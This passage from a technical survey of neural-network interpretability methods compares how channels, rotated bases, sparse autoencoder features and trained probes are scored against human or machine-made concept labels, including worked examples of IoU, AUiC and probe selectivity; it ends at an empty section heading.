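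La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, tested a ResNet18 scene classifier on seven annotated datasets. With human labels, the average IoU for the strongest activations ranged from 0.050 on Cityscapes to 0.098 on a version of ADE20K with 847 classes. Part of that spread comes from vocabulary, since ADE20K's standard label set gave an average of 0.070. For the four weaker activation ranges, the two ADE20K label sets gave averages that differed by at most 0.001. The finer labels therefore seem to help only at the strongest activations, where channels are most specific, although one label set was scored on 512 channels and the other on a random 50.

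Photos unlike the training data can produce misleadingly high scores as well as low ones. La Rosa and Gilpin also labelled a network trained to recognise bird species, using ADE20K's mostly indoor and street scenes. Some of its strongest activations matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328 and "car" with 0.22, far above Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04, although neither is relevant to identifying birds. Methods that set a threshold relative to a channel's own values will always find some strongest activations, whatever the photos show. In photos without birds, a bird channel will still be most active on something, and if that thing has a label, the channel can look like an excellent detector of it.

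Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing photos similar to those the network was trained on. This is good advice for understanding one network, but it is hard to follow when comparing networks trained on different data, because no single set of photos suits them all equally.

### Tags, outlines and machine-made masks

Network Dissection and its extensions need segmentation masks, as *CoSy* (2024) notes, whereas INVERT needs only a tag for each image. The two kinds of annotation give scores on different scales, even for the same concept. Broden treats a scene label such as "kitchen" as a mask covering the whole photo. Suppose a channel fires on a quarter of the area of every kitchen photo and nowhere else. Its IoU with the masks is 0.25, but its AUROC against the image tags is 1, because its activation is higher for every kitchen photo than for any other image.

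Masks take a lot of work to draw, so La Rosa and Gilpin replaced the human annotators with an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which can look for any concept a user types in. The model they mainly use, CAT-Seg, gives each pixel the most likely concept from a list. Users can supply separate lists for, say, objects, parts and colours, so a pixel can still have several labels. The rest of the method is the same as with human masks. They split each channel's activations into five ranges and search for the best combination of up to three concepts.

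On ADE20K, the machine-made masks gave an average IoU of 0.079 for the strongest activations, against 0.070 for human masks. In the other four ranges the difference was at most 0.007, in either direction. The comparison on all seven datasets, again for the strongest activations, is mixed:

| Photos and concept list | IoU with human masks | IoU with CAT-Seg masks |
|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | 0.070 | 0.079 |
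| ADE20K, 847 classes | 0.098 | 0.103 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.078 | 0.080 |
| Pascal-Context | 0.077 | 0.079 |
| Pascal VOC | 0.077 | 0.051 |
| Mapillary Vistas | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Cityscapes | 0.050 | 0.045 |

The only large gap is on Pascal VOC, where the machine-made masks do worse. This is probably because VOC has a short list of objects and people left everything else unlabelled, while CAT-Seg has to assign every pixel to something on the list.

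The choice of segmentation model affects the score as much as the choice between human and machine annotation. On ADE20K, five open-vocabulary models gave scores from 0.064 to 0.082, a range that includes the score from human annotations. The lowest score came from OpenSeed. La Rosa and Gilpin also tested a fixed-vocabulary model with the same backbone and training dataset, and it scored almost the same (0.065). They suggest that the shared backbone may explain the similarity, which would mean that the score partly reflects the model that made the annotations.

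### Better labels, or labels that fit the network?

When machine-made masks give a higher IoU than human ones, they may be more accurate, or the segmentation model may be making the same mistakes as the network. IoU can't distinguish these cases because it only measures agreement between the channel and the masks. Suppose a channel fires on any shiny box with buttons. Human annotators label some of these boxes "CD player" and others "radio", while a segmentation model labels them all "video player". The model's labels are less accurate, but they give a higher IoU because the "video player" masks cover all the boxes the channel fires on.

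In the strongest range on ADE20K, the explanations from human and machine masks shared only 56% of their concepts. One channel was labelled "CD player" with human masks and "video player" with machine masks, and the segmentation model often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. Many of the disagreements came from differences in the level of detail or from concepts that tend to appear together. But for 19% of the concepts, the disagreement was more serious, between things that rarely or never appeared in the same images.

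La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate the explanations from 1 to 5. On ADE20K, human and machine masks both scored 3.53 for how many of the concepts appeared in the activated regions. The machine-made labels scored higher for having the right level of detail (3.19 against 2.98). These ratings are some reason to prefer the machine's names, but they are no evidence that the higher IoU reflects a closer match to what the channels respond to. A more direct test would be to have people check a sample of pixels where the two sets of masks disagree. If the gain in IoU comes mostly from pixels that the machine got wrong, it reflects a fit to the network's errors.

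The case for machine-made masks is much stronger where no suitable human masks exist. For the bird classifier, La Rosa and Gilpin used photos of birds and gave CAT-Seg a list of species, colours and body parts. The IoU for the strongest activations was 0.077, compared with 0.052 using ADE20K and its human masks. The images, list and annotator all changed, so the difference in IoU is weak evidence. People's ratings of how relevant the concepts were to the task are more persuasive, since they rose from 1.51 to 4.30.

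Users can also revise the list of concepts after looking at a channel. One channel in a scene classifier seemed to respond to shop windows, but ADE20K had no label for them, so the method chose "trade name" and similar concepts. Adding the missing concepts raised the IoU. La Rosa and Gilpin argue that this is safe because the search discards concepts that fit badly. This does rule out arbitrary labels, but a person who picks concepts by looking at the activations is still fitting the vocabulary to the network. They should therefore compute the final score on new photos.

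Revising the list also removes the guarantee that adding concepts can't lower AUiC. CAT-Seg gives each pixel only one concept from the list, so adding "shop window" takes pixels away from "window". A channel that fires on all windows may then match neither concept as well as it matched the original "window".

### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas combine the existing labels instead of adding new ones. Their compositional explanations are logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which describes a channel that fires on water that isn't blue. They score a formula by the IoU between the channel's mask and the pixels where the formula is true.

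To see how a formula can improve the match, take a channel that is on at 100 pixels:

| Formula | Pixels where true | Shared with channel | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 60 | 30 | 30/130 = 0.23 |
| water OR river | 100 | 45 | 45/155 = 0.29 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 60 | 40 | 40/120 = 0.33 |

With 1,198 concepts, three ways of joining them and at most three concepts per formula, there are about 15 billion possible formulas, too many to try them all. Mu and Andreas therefore use a beam search, which builds formulas one concept at a time, as INVERT does, and keeps the ten best at each step.

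Mu and Andreas applied the search to the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 scene classifier. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some of the longer formulas are clearly better descriptions. For example, one channel was labeled "bullring" when the search was limited to one concept (IoU 0.05). With ten, the label became a list of sports grounds that included tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields (IoU 0.17). Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 channels and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination. The other 31% of channels responded to at least some unrelated things.

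But raising the limit on formula length can't lower the best IoU, for the same reason that a longer concept list can't. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, found that formulas of length three had a higher IoU than single concepts for 99.8% to 100% of the channels in four networks.

It takes very little for an extra concept to help. Suppose the current formula has intersection I and union U, and a new concept that doesn't overlap with it has i pixels where the channel is on and e pixels where it is off. Joining them with OR gives

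(I + i) / (U + e),

which is higher than I/U whenever i/e is higher than I/U. At the average starting IoU of 0.059, this means that OR helps if about 6% of the new concept's pixels fall where the channel is on. A typical unrelated concept wouldn't reach that, since these channels are on at only 0.5% of pixels. But a rare concept that appears in one or two photos easily could by luck, and so could one that merely tends to appear near the real target.

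With so many candidate formulas, one can easily score well by luck. Under the worst-case bound of Yan and colleagues, with 1,000 marked examples and 95% confidence, the possible error in IoU rises from 0.07 for single concepts to 0.12 for formulas of length three. An error of 0.12 is larger than the mean IoU of 0.099 that Mu and Andreas reached with formulas of length ten. Typical errors are smaller, but the shuffled baseline is even more necessary here than for single concepts, and it has to repeat the search for formulas.

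Makinwa and colleagues propose a second measure, detection accuracy. It is calculated over the images where a formula is true somewhere, as the share in which the channel fires on at least part of that area. The single concept scored higher than the longer formula for between 38% and 56% of channels, so the measure doesn't automatically reward length. But it doesn't penalize activations outside the concept's area, so a channel that fires everywhere would get a perfect score for any concept.

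Plain IoU can mislead even more when labels apply to whole inputs. Mu and Andreas also studied a language model that takes two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron's formula is true when the first sentence contains a noun and the second contains none of "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody". The neuron had an IoU of 0.586 with this formula, though Mu and Andreas call its function unclear. The formula must be true for most sentence pairs, so any neuron that fires often will overlap with it. A neuron with a recognisable rule about gender, which fires when "man" appears only in the first sentence, had an IoU of just 0.123.

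Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it discards partial formulas that score low. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduces a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU, for formulas of up to three concepts. On Broden, beam search returned a different formula for 9% of the tested channels in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. The scores barely changed. Where the formulas differed in the ResNet, the average IoU was 0.077 with the new search and 0.073 with beam search.

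Two formulas can have the same IoU but different meanings, which matters more for people who read the formulas than for people who compare layers. For one channel, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the channel ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so it can't support that claim. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU without the unsupported claim.

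### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To compare two layers of one network, researchers should use the same photos, concept list, annotator, maximum formula length and rule for choosing θ for both. The result can still depend on the list, because a layer with object channels will score higher on a list of objects than a layer with colour channels. Researchers can check this by removing one kind of concept at a time and seeing whether the ranking changes.

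A comparison of annotation schemes should change one property of the labels and keep the network, layer and photos the same. The ADE20K test of human and machine masks nearly does this, since both sets of masks used the same photos and concept names. A shuffled baseline for each set would make the test stronger, because masks that cover more of the image overlap more by chance.

Networks trained on different kinds of photos are the hardest to compare. If one was trained on street photos and the other on bird photos, each should be scored on both sets, with the same concept list and a separate baseline for each set. If a network scores higher only on photos like its training data, that similarity may be the only reason for its lead.

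## Single channels, rotated bases and learned directions

AUiC and Network Dissection both score a layer one channel at a time. Single channels are convenient to inspect, but they are only one set of axes for describing the layer's output, and the rest of the network can often use other axes just as well.

### The same network with different channels

Suppose a layer outputs a list of numbers r, and the next layer starts by computing Wr, where W is a matrix of weights. Let Q be a rotation matrix. Its transpose Qᵀ reverses the rotation, so QᵀQr = r. If we make the first layer output Qr and replace the next layer's weights with WQᵀ, the next layer computes WQᵀQr = Wr, as before. The network's predictions stay the same, but each channel of the rotated layer is a mixture of the old channels.

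To see what this does to AUiC, take 1,000 locations and two concepts, "wheel" and "red". Channel A detects wheels and channel B detects red things. A rotation by 45° turns them into channels C and D:

| Location | Number of locations | A | B | C = (A + B)/√2 | D = (B − A)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| wheel, not red | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| red, not a wheel | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
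| red wheel | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

A and B are perfect detectors, so the original layer has an AUiC of 1. After the rotation, C scores best with a low threshold, which turns it on at all 300 locations that have a wheel or something red and gives it a balanced IoU of 0.771 with either concept. D's best match is "red", at 0.694, because D is on at red things that aren't wheels. AUiC is therefore (0.771 − 0.5) + (0.694 − 0.5) = 0.465, even though the next layer can recover A and B exactly, as (C − D)/√2 and (C + D)/√2.

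A linear probe could undo the rotation in the same way, so it could read both concepts equally well from either layer.

### Random rotations of AlexNet

Bau and colleagues used rotations to test two hypotheses about why some channels look interpretable. The first was that concepts appear in most directions, so the natural basis is not special. They treated this as the default because earlier research had found single channels no more meaningful than random combinations of channels. The second was that interpretable directions are rare, and training lines them up with single channels. A random rotation should leave the number of detected concepts about the same under the first hypothesis but lower it under the second.

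Network Dissection took the 256 channels of conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and applied a rotation drawn uniformly at random from all rotations of the 256-dimensional space. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. When the rotation was applied in steps, as Qᵅ with α going from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation), the number of detectors fell as α rose. Since the rotated layer supports exactly the same predictions, the paper concludes that a layer's interpretability is separate from how well it discriminates between inputs.

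This is strong evidence against the default hypothesis, but random directions are a weak baseline. In 256 dimensions, a random direction mixes all the channels, and its largest weight is typically about 0.19, which puts it about 79° from the nearest axis. If the layer had a few hundred excellent directions away from its axes, a random rotation would almost certainly miss them too. The experiment shows that channels are better than typical directions, but it doesn't show whether they are the best ones.

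### How the activation function anchors the axes

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, trace the special role of channels to the activation function, which a network applies to each channel separately. The most common one in networks like AlexNet is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They asked which changes to the numbers going into an activation function σ the next layer could still undo afterwards. Formally, an invertible matrix A qualifies if there is an invertible matrix B such that

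σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x.

The answer depends on the function:

| Activation function | Changes that the next layer can undo |
|---|---|
| none | any invertible matrix, including every rotation |
| ReLU | reordering channels and multiplying each by a positive number |
| sigmoid | reordering channels |
| Gaussian | reordering channels and flipping their signs |

The 45° rotation from the example shows why ReLU rules out most rotations. If the rotation comes before ReLU, channel D's −0.71 becomes 0, so (C, D) is (0.71, 0) for a plain wheel and (1.41, 0) for a red one. The next layer should recover A = 1 in both cases, but any weighted sum of C and D is twice as large for the red wheel as for the plain one.

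In a ReLU network, then, training can treat the axes differently from other directions. Without an activation function, the rotated network has the same architecture with different weights, and the architecture favours neither version. ReLU does allow channels to be reordered or rescaled, but these changes don't affect AUiC, because channel order doesn't matter and θ can be rescaled along with the channel.

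Godfrey and colleagues checked the theory by altering one layer of a small image classifier before its ReLU, freezing the network up to that point, and retraining the rest. Reordering and rescaling the channels reduced accuracy much less than rotating them did. They also connected the early layers of one network to the later layers of another trained from different random weights. When the connection could only reorder and rescale channels, accuracy dropped by less than 10% at all but one layer. Accuracy barely dropped with an unrestricted linear connection, so the channels of separately trained networks correspond only roughly.

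They then repeated the rotation experiment on three ImageNet classifiers:

- In a standard ResNet-50, where each residual block ends in a ReLU, the share of interpretable channels fell with rotation, as in AlexNet.
- In a ResNet-50 trained without those final ReLUs, the share stayed flat.
- In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also has no activation function at that point, the share rose.

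The theory predicts this flat result. The modified ResNet-50 still classified 76.1% of images correctly. Both networks without the final activation function also had far fewer interpretable channels in any basis, so removing it didn't just spread the same detectors over different directions.

The theory doesn't predict the rise in ConvNeXt, since nothing in it implies that the axes should be worse than random directions. Duplication may explain the rise. If a few directions carry very large activations, a rotation mixes them into every channel, and many channels could then match the same concept. That would raise the share of interpretable channels without adding concepts. Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by counting unique concepts.

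### Transformers have a weaker anchor

Transformers pass a running list of numbers, the residual stream, from block to block. Each block reads the stream and adds its result to it, and no activation function acts on the stream between blocks. As *ARO* (2026) explains, the usual normalisation step, RMSNorm, commutes with rotation because it only rescales the list according to its magnitude. We can therefore rotate everything that writes to the stream, including the input embeddings, and counter-rotate everything that reads from it, including the final output layer, without changing what the model computes, as long as we use the same rotation at every layer.

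Unlike the coordinates of the residual stream, the hidden channels inside a transformer's MLP blocks pass through an activation function. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) treats these channels as privileged axes and finds no matching guarantee for the stream's coordinates. AUiC therefore has a clearer meaning for MLP channels than for the stream.

In practice, the stream's axes are not completely arbitrary. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that a privileged basis emerges, which researchers attribute to Adam, the usual training algorithm. Adam adjusts its step size separately for each weight, so training can depend on the axes even when the model's function doesn't. Normalisation steps that multiply each channel by its own learned factor also make the axes less arbitrary.

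*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that the residual streams of separately trained copies of a transformer differ by what looks like a uniformly random rotation. A dictionary of features learned on one copy failed completely on another, but a single rotation restored most of its accuracy. After the rotation, the dictionary explained 85% to 99% of the variance in Pythia-70m, a small language model.

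Two measurements support the claim that the rotation is random, but they can't rule out that each copy keeps its concepts on single channels. The rotation's distance from the identity matrix is close to √(2d), the value expected for a random rotation of a stream with d channels, and its eigenvalues match those of random rotations. But if the copies had the same channels in a different order, the matrix connecting them would also be about √(2d) from the identity, and its eigenvalues would usually be spread evenly too. A more direct test would be to check whether each row of the matrix has one large entry, as in a reordering, or many small ones.

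For any layer without a clear anchor, researchers should report AUiC for the natural basis and its average over several random rotations. If the two are similar, the score is little evidence about the channels themselves, and a method that searches over directions is a better choice.

### Searching for a better rotation

Doumanoglou and colleagues looked for a rotation that makes a layer more interpretable, without using concept labels. They observed that many concepts exclude each other. An image patch may show a car, a plane or the sky, but rarely more than one, so only a few detectors in a good basis should fire at each location.

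Their detectors combine a direction wᵢ with a threshold bᵢ. At a location where the layer's output is x, detector i has the value

yᵢ = σ((wᵢ·x − bᵢ)/M),

where σ is here the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and M sets how sharply the detector switches on. Dividing each yᵢ by the sum of all of them gives shares qᵢ, and training minimises the entropy −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ, which is lowest when one detector has the whole share.

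Low entropy isn't enough, because it depends only on each detector's share of the total activation. If every detector were barely on, one could still account for nearly all of that total. Doumanoglou and colleagues added a term that rewards strong activation by the leading detector. Another term penalises detectors that almost never fire, and a third encourages a wide margin between on and off. They kept all the directions at right angles, so the result is a rotation of the original channels.

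The researchers tested the method on the last convolutional or pooling layer of four image classifiers, using S¹, which adds up the IoUs of all detectors, and S², which counts only the best detector for each concept. Without the penalty for inactive detectors, the learned bases had a much lower S¹ than the natural basis in ResNet18 and VGG16, the two networks where they tried this. Adding the penalty raised S¹ well above that of the natural basis in both networks. S² also improved clearly in ResNet18 but stayed about the same in VGG16. The full method also improved on the natural basis in AlexNet and GoogLeNet.

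By these scores, the natural basis is therefore not the most interpretable one, but part of the gain may come from the learned thresholds.

### Labelled directions against unlabelled ones

Doumanoglou and colleagues also compared their unsupervised bases with a supervised one, with a separately trained direction for each of 660 objects and parts. The supervised basis had the highest S², by a wide margin in ResNet18. But the unsupervised bases had a higher S¹ than the supervised one in both ResNet18 and VGG16, and in VGG16 even the natural basis had a higher S¹ than the supervised one.

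The supervised basis scores highest on S² because each of its directions corresponds to a different concept. The other bases had only 512 directions, several of which could match the same concept. These repeats count towards S¹, so the unsupervised basis can score highest on that measure. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that the unsupervised basis may include several directions for one concept, which would show a limitation of methods that learn only one direction per concept.

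That is possible, but a higher S¹ is weak evidence for it. Suppose two detectors each find a different half of the sky perfectly. Each has an IoU of 0.5, so together they add 1 to S¹, the same as one perfect detector. Splitting a concept therefore raises S¹ only if the parts are easier to detect than the whole, or if the detectors overlap. The labelling also favours the unsupervised basis, because each of its directions is given the concept that fits it best, while a supervised direction keeps its assigned concept even if that concept is hard to detect. A better test would combine all the unsupervised masks for "sky" and check whether the result has a higher IoU than the single supervised detector.

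The angles between the supervised directions were close to 90°:

| Network | Mean angle | Standard deviation | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 85.67° | 3.77° | 45.5° | 99.5° |
| VGG16 | 88.23° | 2.84° | 57.71° | 100.0° |

Doumanoglou and colleagues take this as support for keeping directions at right angles. However, angles between random directions in 512 dimensions are also close to 90°, with a standard deviation of about 2.5°. The exceptions are more informative. The closest pair among 660 random directions would be about 79° apart, so an angle of 45.5° suggests that some concepts share much of their representation. This is plausible for a car and its wheels, and the researchers acknowledge that a basis of perpendicular directions can't handle such pairs. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas later dropped the right-angle requirement in *Learning Encoding-Decoding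 Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) and learned separate directions for reading and writing each concept.

### More directions than channels

A rotation of 512 channels gives at most 512 directions, but a network may represent more concepts than it has channels. It can do this by giving them overlapping directions, an idea called superposition, which works best if only a few of the concepts are present at once. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover such directions. An encoder turns the layer's output e into a much longer list of feature activations z, and a decoder rebuilds the output from it:

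z = σ(W₁(e − b) + c), ê = W₂z + b,

where σ is now ReLU or a similar function, and b and c are learned offsets. Each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises the error between e and ê while keeping most of z at zero. One type of autoencoder does this with a penalty on the total activation, while another, TopK, simply keeps the K largest activations.

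Rotating the layer has little effect on a sparse autoencoder, since it can rotate its own weights to match. However, its features depend on choices such as the size of its dictionary, the set of directions it learns. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared features with human labels for birds and everyday objects using the F₁ score, which ranks matches in the same order as IoU. Larger dictionaries scored higher partly because they offer more candidates for each concept, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder.

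A concept can also split across features. One feature might respond to stripes and another to bellies, so neither matches "striped belly" well. Klotz and colleagues therefore built small groups of features for each concept, adding one feature at a time and counting the group as on if any member was on. These groups consistently matched the labels better than single features did.

They then made pairs of images that differed in exactly one property, such as a solid or striped belly, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off accordingly. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to do worse on this test, so some of the better matches must have come from things that merely accompany the concept. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

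### Two scores for vision autoencoders

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, evaluated vision autoencoders with two scores that need no concept annotations. The Monosemanticity Score measures whether the images that activate a feature look alike. With n images, it is

MS = Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / (n(n − 1)), summed over all pairs of different images,

where aᵢ is the feature's activation on image i, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two images according to another vision model.

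The Autointerpretability Score (AIS) measures how well a short description can predict a feature's activations. Chiaburu and colleagues divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had a model caption every square. A language model read the captions and activations for five images that strongly activated the feature, and described what they had in common. It then used this description to predict the activations on ten other images, five strongly activating and five random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. In a check on one autoencoder, shuffling the captions reduced the score from 0.35 to about zero.

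They tested three types of autoencoder on three vision models and three datasets. Here are the averages over the nine combinations for each type:

| Autoencoder | Share of features active | Monosemanticity Score | AIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 50% | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching Pursuit, which picks features one at a time | 0.8% | 0.006 | 0.35 |

Which autoencoder is best depends on the score used. Chiaburu and colleagues found no strong correlation between the scores across the 27 combinations, and concluded that no single score of this kind can establish that features are interpretable.

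Some of the disagreement probably comes from the formula for the Monosemanticity Score. It divides by the number of image pairs, not by the total weight aᵢaⱼ, so features that rarely fire score low no matter how consistent they are. A feature that is fully on for 10% of the images, all practically identical, and off for the rest can score at most about 0.01. The averages above follow the share of active features, as the formula would lead us to expect.

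A user study gives AIS some support. In it, 16 people did the same task for two features, and their scores on 14 images had a correlation of 0.62 with the language model's. With so little data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared autoencoder features with the raw channels of DINO, a vision transformer, at four depths. They used bird photos and the ReLU autoencoder, and scored up to 200 features or channels in each case. The last column gives the number of raw channels they left out of the AIS because the true and predicted activations were all zero.

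| Layer | MS, autoencoder | MS, raw | AIS, autoencoder | AIS, raw | Raw channels left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.299 | 0.297 | 181 |
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.061 | 0.397 | 0.277 | 167 |
| 8 | 0.045 | 0.061 | 0.297 | 0.238 | 127 |
| final | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.349 | 0.276 | 2 |

Raw channels have a higher Monosemanticity Score than autoencoder features at every layer, though only by 0.0005 at layer 2. This may again reflect how often the raw channels fire. Autoencoder features have the higher AIS. The AIS comparison is most reliable at the final layer, where the raw average includes nearly all the channels. At layer 2 it includes only about 19, and counting the omitted channels as zero would lower the average from 0.297 to about 0.03.

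Chiaburu and colleagues describe the earlier layers as more interpretable, but the autoencoder's AIS rises and falls with depth, and its peak at layer 5 comes from a single model and dataset. The way features were selected also complicates the comparison with raw channels. After removing features that rarely fired, the researchers scored the 200 of each with the highest average activation. That is more than half of DINO's 384 channels but less than 2% of the autoencoder's 12,288 features, so the autoencoder's scores may not be typical of its features as a whole. Scoring a random sample of each would make the comparison fairer.

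## Trained probes and the areas under their curves

Probing starts from a concept, whereas sparse autoencoders and learned rotations find directions first and match them to concepts afterwards. Training the same kind of probe on the same examples at every layer gives one accuracy per layer, measured on held-out examples.

A linear probe computes w·x + b from the layer's output x, with one weight per channel, and predicts that the concept is present if the result is positive.

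For text, the researcher must also reduce a sequence of activations to a single list of numbers. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* averages over all the word pieces. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) compares that average with the activations at the final position in the language model Llama-3-8B. For the concept "ambition", a probe on the average reached 87% accuracy at layer 0, where the model has looked up each word piece but hasn't yet combined them. Word choice alone is apparently enough to recognise most texts about ambition, so a score of 90% at a later layer would mean that the layers in between added little.

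### A perfect probe on a layer that scores zero

A layer can score almost nothing on AUiC while a linear probe reads every concept perfectly. Take four concepts that occur independently, each at half of all locations, and write c₁ to c₄ for their labels (1 if present, 0 if not). Suppose the layer has four channels:

A = c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄
B = c₁ − c₂ + c₃ − c₄
C = c₁ + c₂ − c₃ − c₄
D = c₁ − c₂ − c₃ + c₄

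Channel A's value is the number of concepts present. One of its best matches with the first concept, c₁, uses a θ that turns A on wherever at least two concepts are present. Out of every 16 locations, A is then on at 11, and c₁ is present at 8, including 7 of those 11. The IoU is 7/12 and the complement IoU is 4/9, so the balanced IoU is 0.514. The other channels do no better, and the layer's AUiC is 0.028. But a linear probe can add the four channels and divide by 4, which gives c₁ exactly. Using other combinations of plus and minus signs in the sum gives the other three concepts.

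If eight channels mix eight concepts in the same way, no channel scores above 0.46 with any concept, so AUiC is exactly 0 even though the probe is still perfect.

### Straight and curved boundaries

A linear probe can also miss concepts that a layer represents clearly. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give the example of stripes in a network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras. If a layer puts each animal in its own corner of a square, with tigers and zebras diagonally opposite, a straight line can cut off any one animal but can't separate the striped animals from the plain ones.

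They therefore replaced the linear probe with a kernel probe, which classifies a new example by how close it is to the training examples. Its boundary can curve around several separate clusters. Rotating the layer doesn't affect this probe, because rotation leaves all distances unchanged.

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared the linear and kernel probes at several layers of three networks, which classified handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds. For each concept, they trained the probes on 200 examples with the concept and 200 without it, then tested them on 100 others. The kernel probe was clearly more accurate, especially in the deeper layers, where linear probes often lost accuracy. Kernel probes seemed to improve with depth. Which layer scores best can therefore depend on the type of probe.

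They attribute the linear probe's decline to the deeper layers having fewer channels, because a flat boundary separates points more easily in a space with more dimensions. But this is true of any labels, including random ones. A linear probe can almost always separate 400 examples perfectly in a layer with 400 or more channels. The number of channels therefore explains high accuracy on the training examples but not on new ones.

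The choice of concepts may explain more. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts for their unambiguous link to the classes. If every 8 has a loop, a probe can recognise the digit and infer the loop from it. Networks tend to group inputs by class in their last layers, and a kernel probe is good at picking out groups. Its rising accuracy may therefore mean that the classes, rather than the concepts, become easier to read with depth. It would help to test the probes on examples where the concept varies within a class, such as 2s written with and without a loop.

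### Choosing the layer to probe

Many studies choose a layer informally. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) notes that they often probe the final layer, or try a range of layers and report the best one. The best score is partly luck. With 200 test examples and a true accuracy of 80%, a single measurement has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. If 32 layers were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would overstate the true accuracy by almost 6 points on average. The real bias is smaller because all the layers are tested on the same examples. Still, as with AUiC, it is better to choose the layer on one set of examples and score it on another.

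Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *Concept Probing*, automatically choose which layer to probe. They score each layer by combining how informative its representations are about the concept with how regular they are with respect to it, and they validated this criterion on several networks and datasets. A score based on information alone would never rank a later layer above the raw input. Regularity matters because a probe has to learn the relationship from limited examples.

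*Geometric Evolution Maps* instead follows a concept's direction from layer to layer and picks the layer where the direction settles. This is possible in a transformer because every block reads from and writes to the same residual stream. It wouldn't work directly in a convolutional network, where each layer has its own channels, with no natural way to compare directions across layers. A direction can also settle on something that merely accompanies the concept, so stability isn't enough to show that the probe has found the concept itself.

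### What a probe learns by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe can learn without much help from the layer. They studied ELMo, a language model with a layer of word embeddings and two further layers that take context into account. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag each time the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can do well only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. They then define

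selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On ELMo's first contextual layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, and it could have learned almost any set of tags. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its real-task accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

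The control works because its random tags carry over from the training sentences to the test sentences. *What are They Thinking?* uses a simpler control that randomises either the labels or the activations. If every example gets its own random label, no probe can beat chance on new examples, however flexible it is. This kind of control can catch mistakes like an overlap between training and test data, but it doesn't measure how much the probe can learn by itself.

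*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) adapts selectivity to AlphaZero, a network that plays the board game Hex. Its control shuffles the cells of the board at random, in the same way for every board. A concept such as a "bridge" between two pieces still forms a consistent pattern that a probe could learn, but the positions no longer make sense as Hex. The gap in accuracy between real and shuffled boards therefore depends more on how the network processes real positions and less on memorisation.

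Selectivity can also change which layer ranks first. These are the results for ELMo with a linear probe, in percent. The first row is for an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings.

| Layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| first contextual | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| second contextual | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

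Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words, which would explain why they are slightly more accurate than probes on the second. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the second layer represents parts of speech better. The second layer has higher selectivity only because its control accuracy is 6 points lower. A layer can have lower control accuracy just because it contains less information about which word it is processing, so selectivity is more useful for choosing a probe than for ranking layers.

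### When something else stands in for the concept

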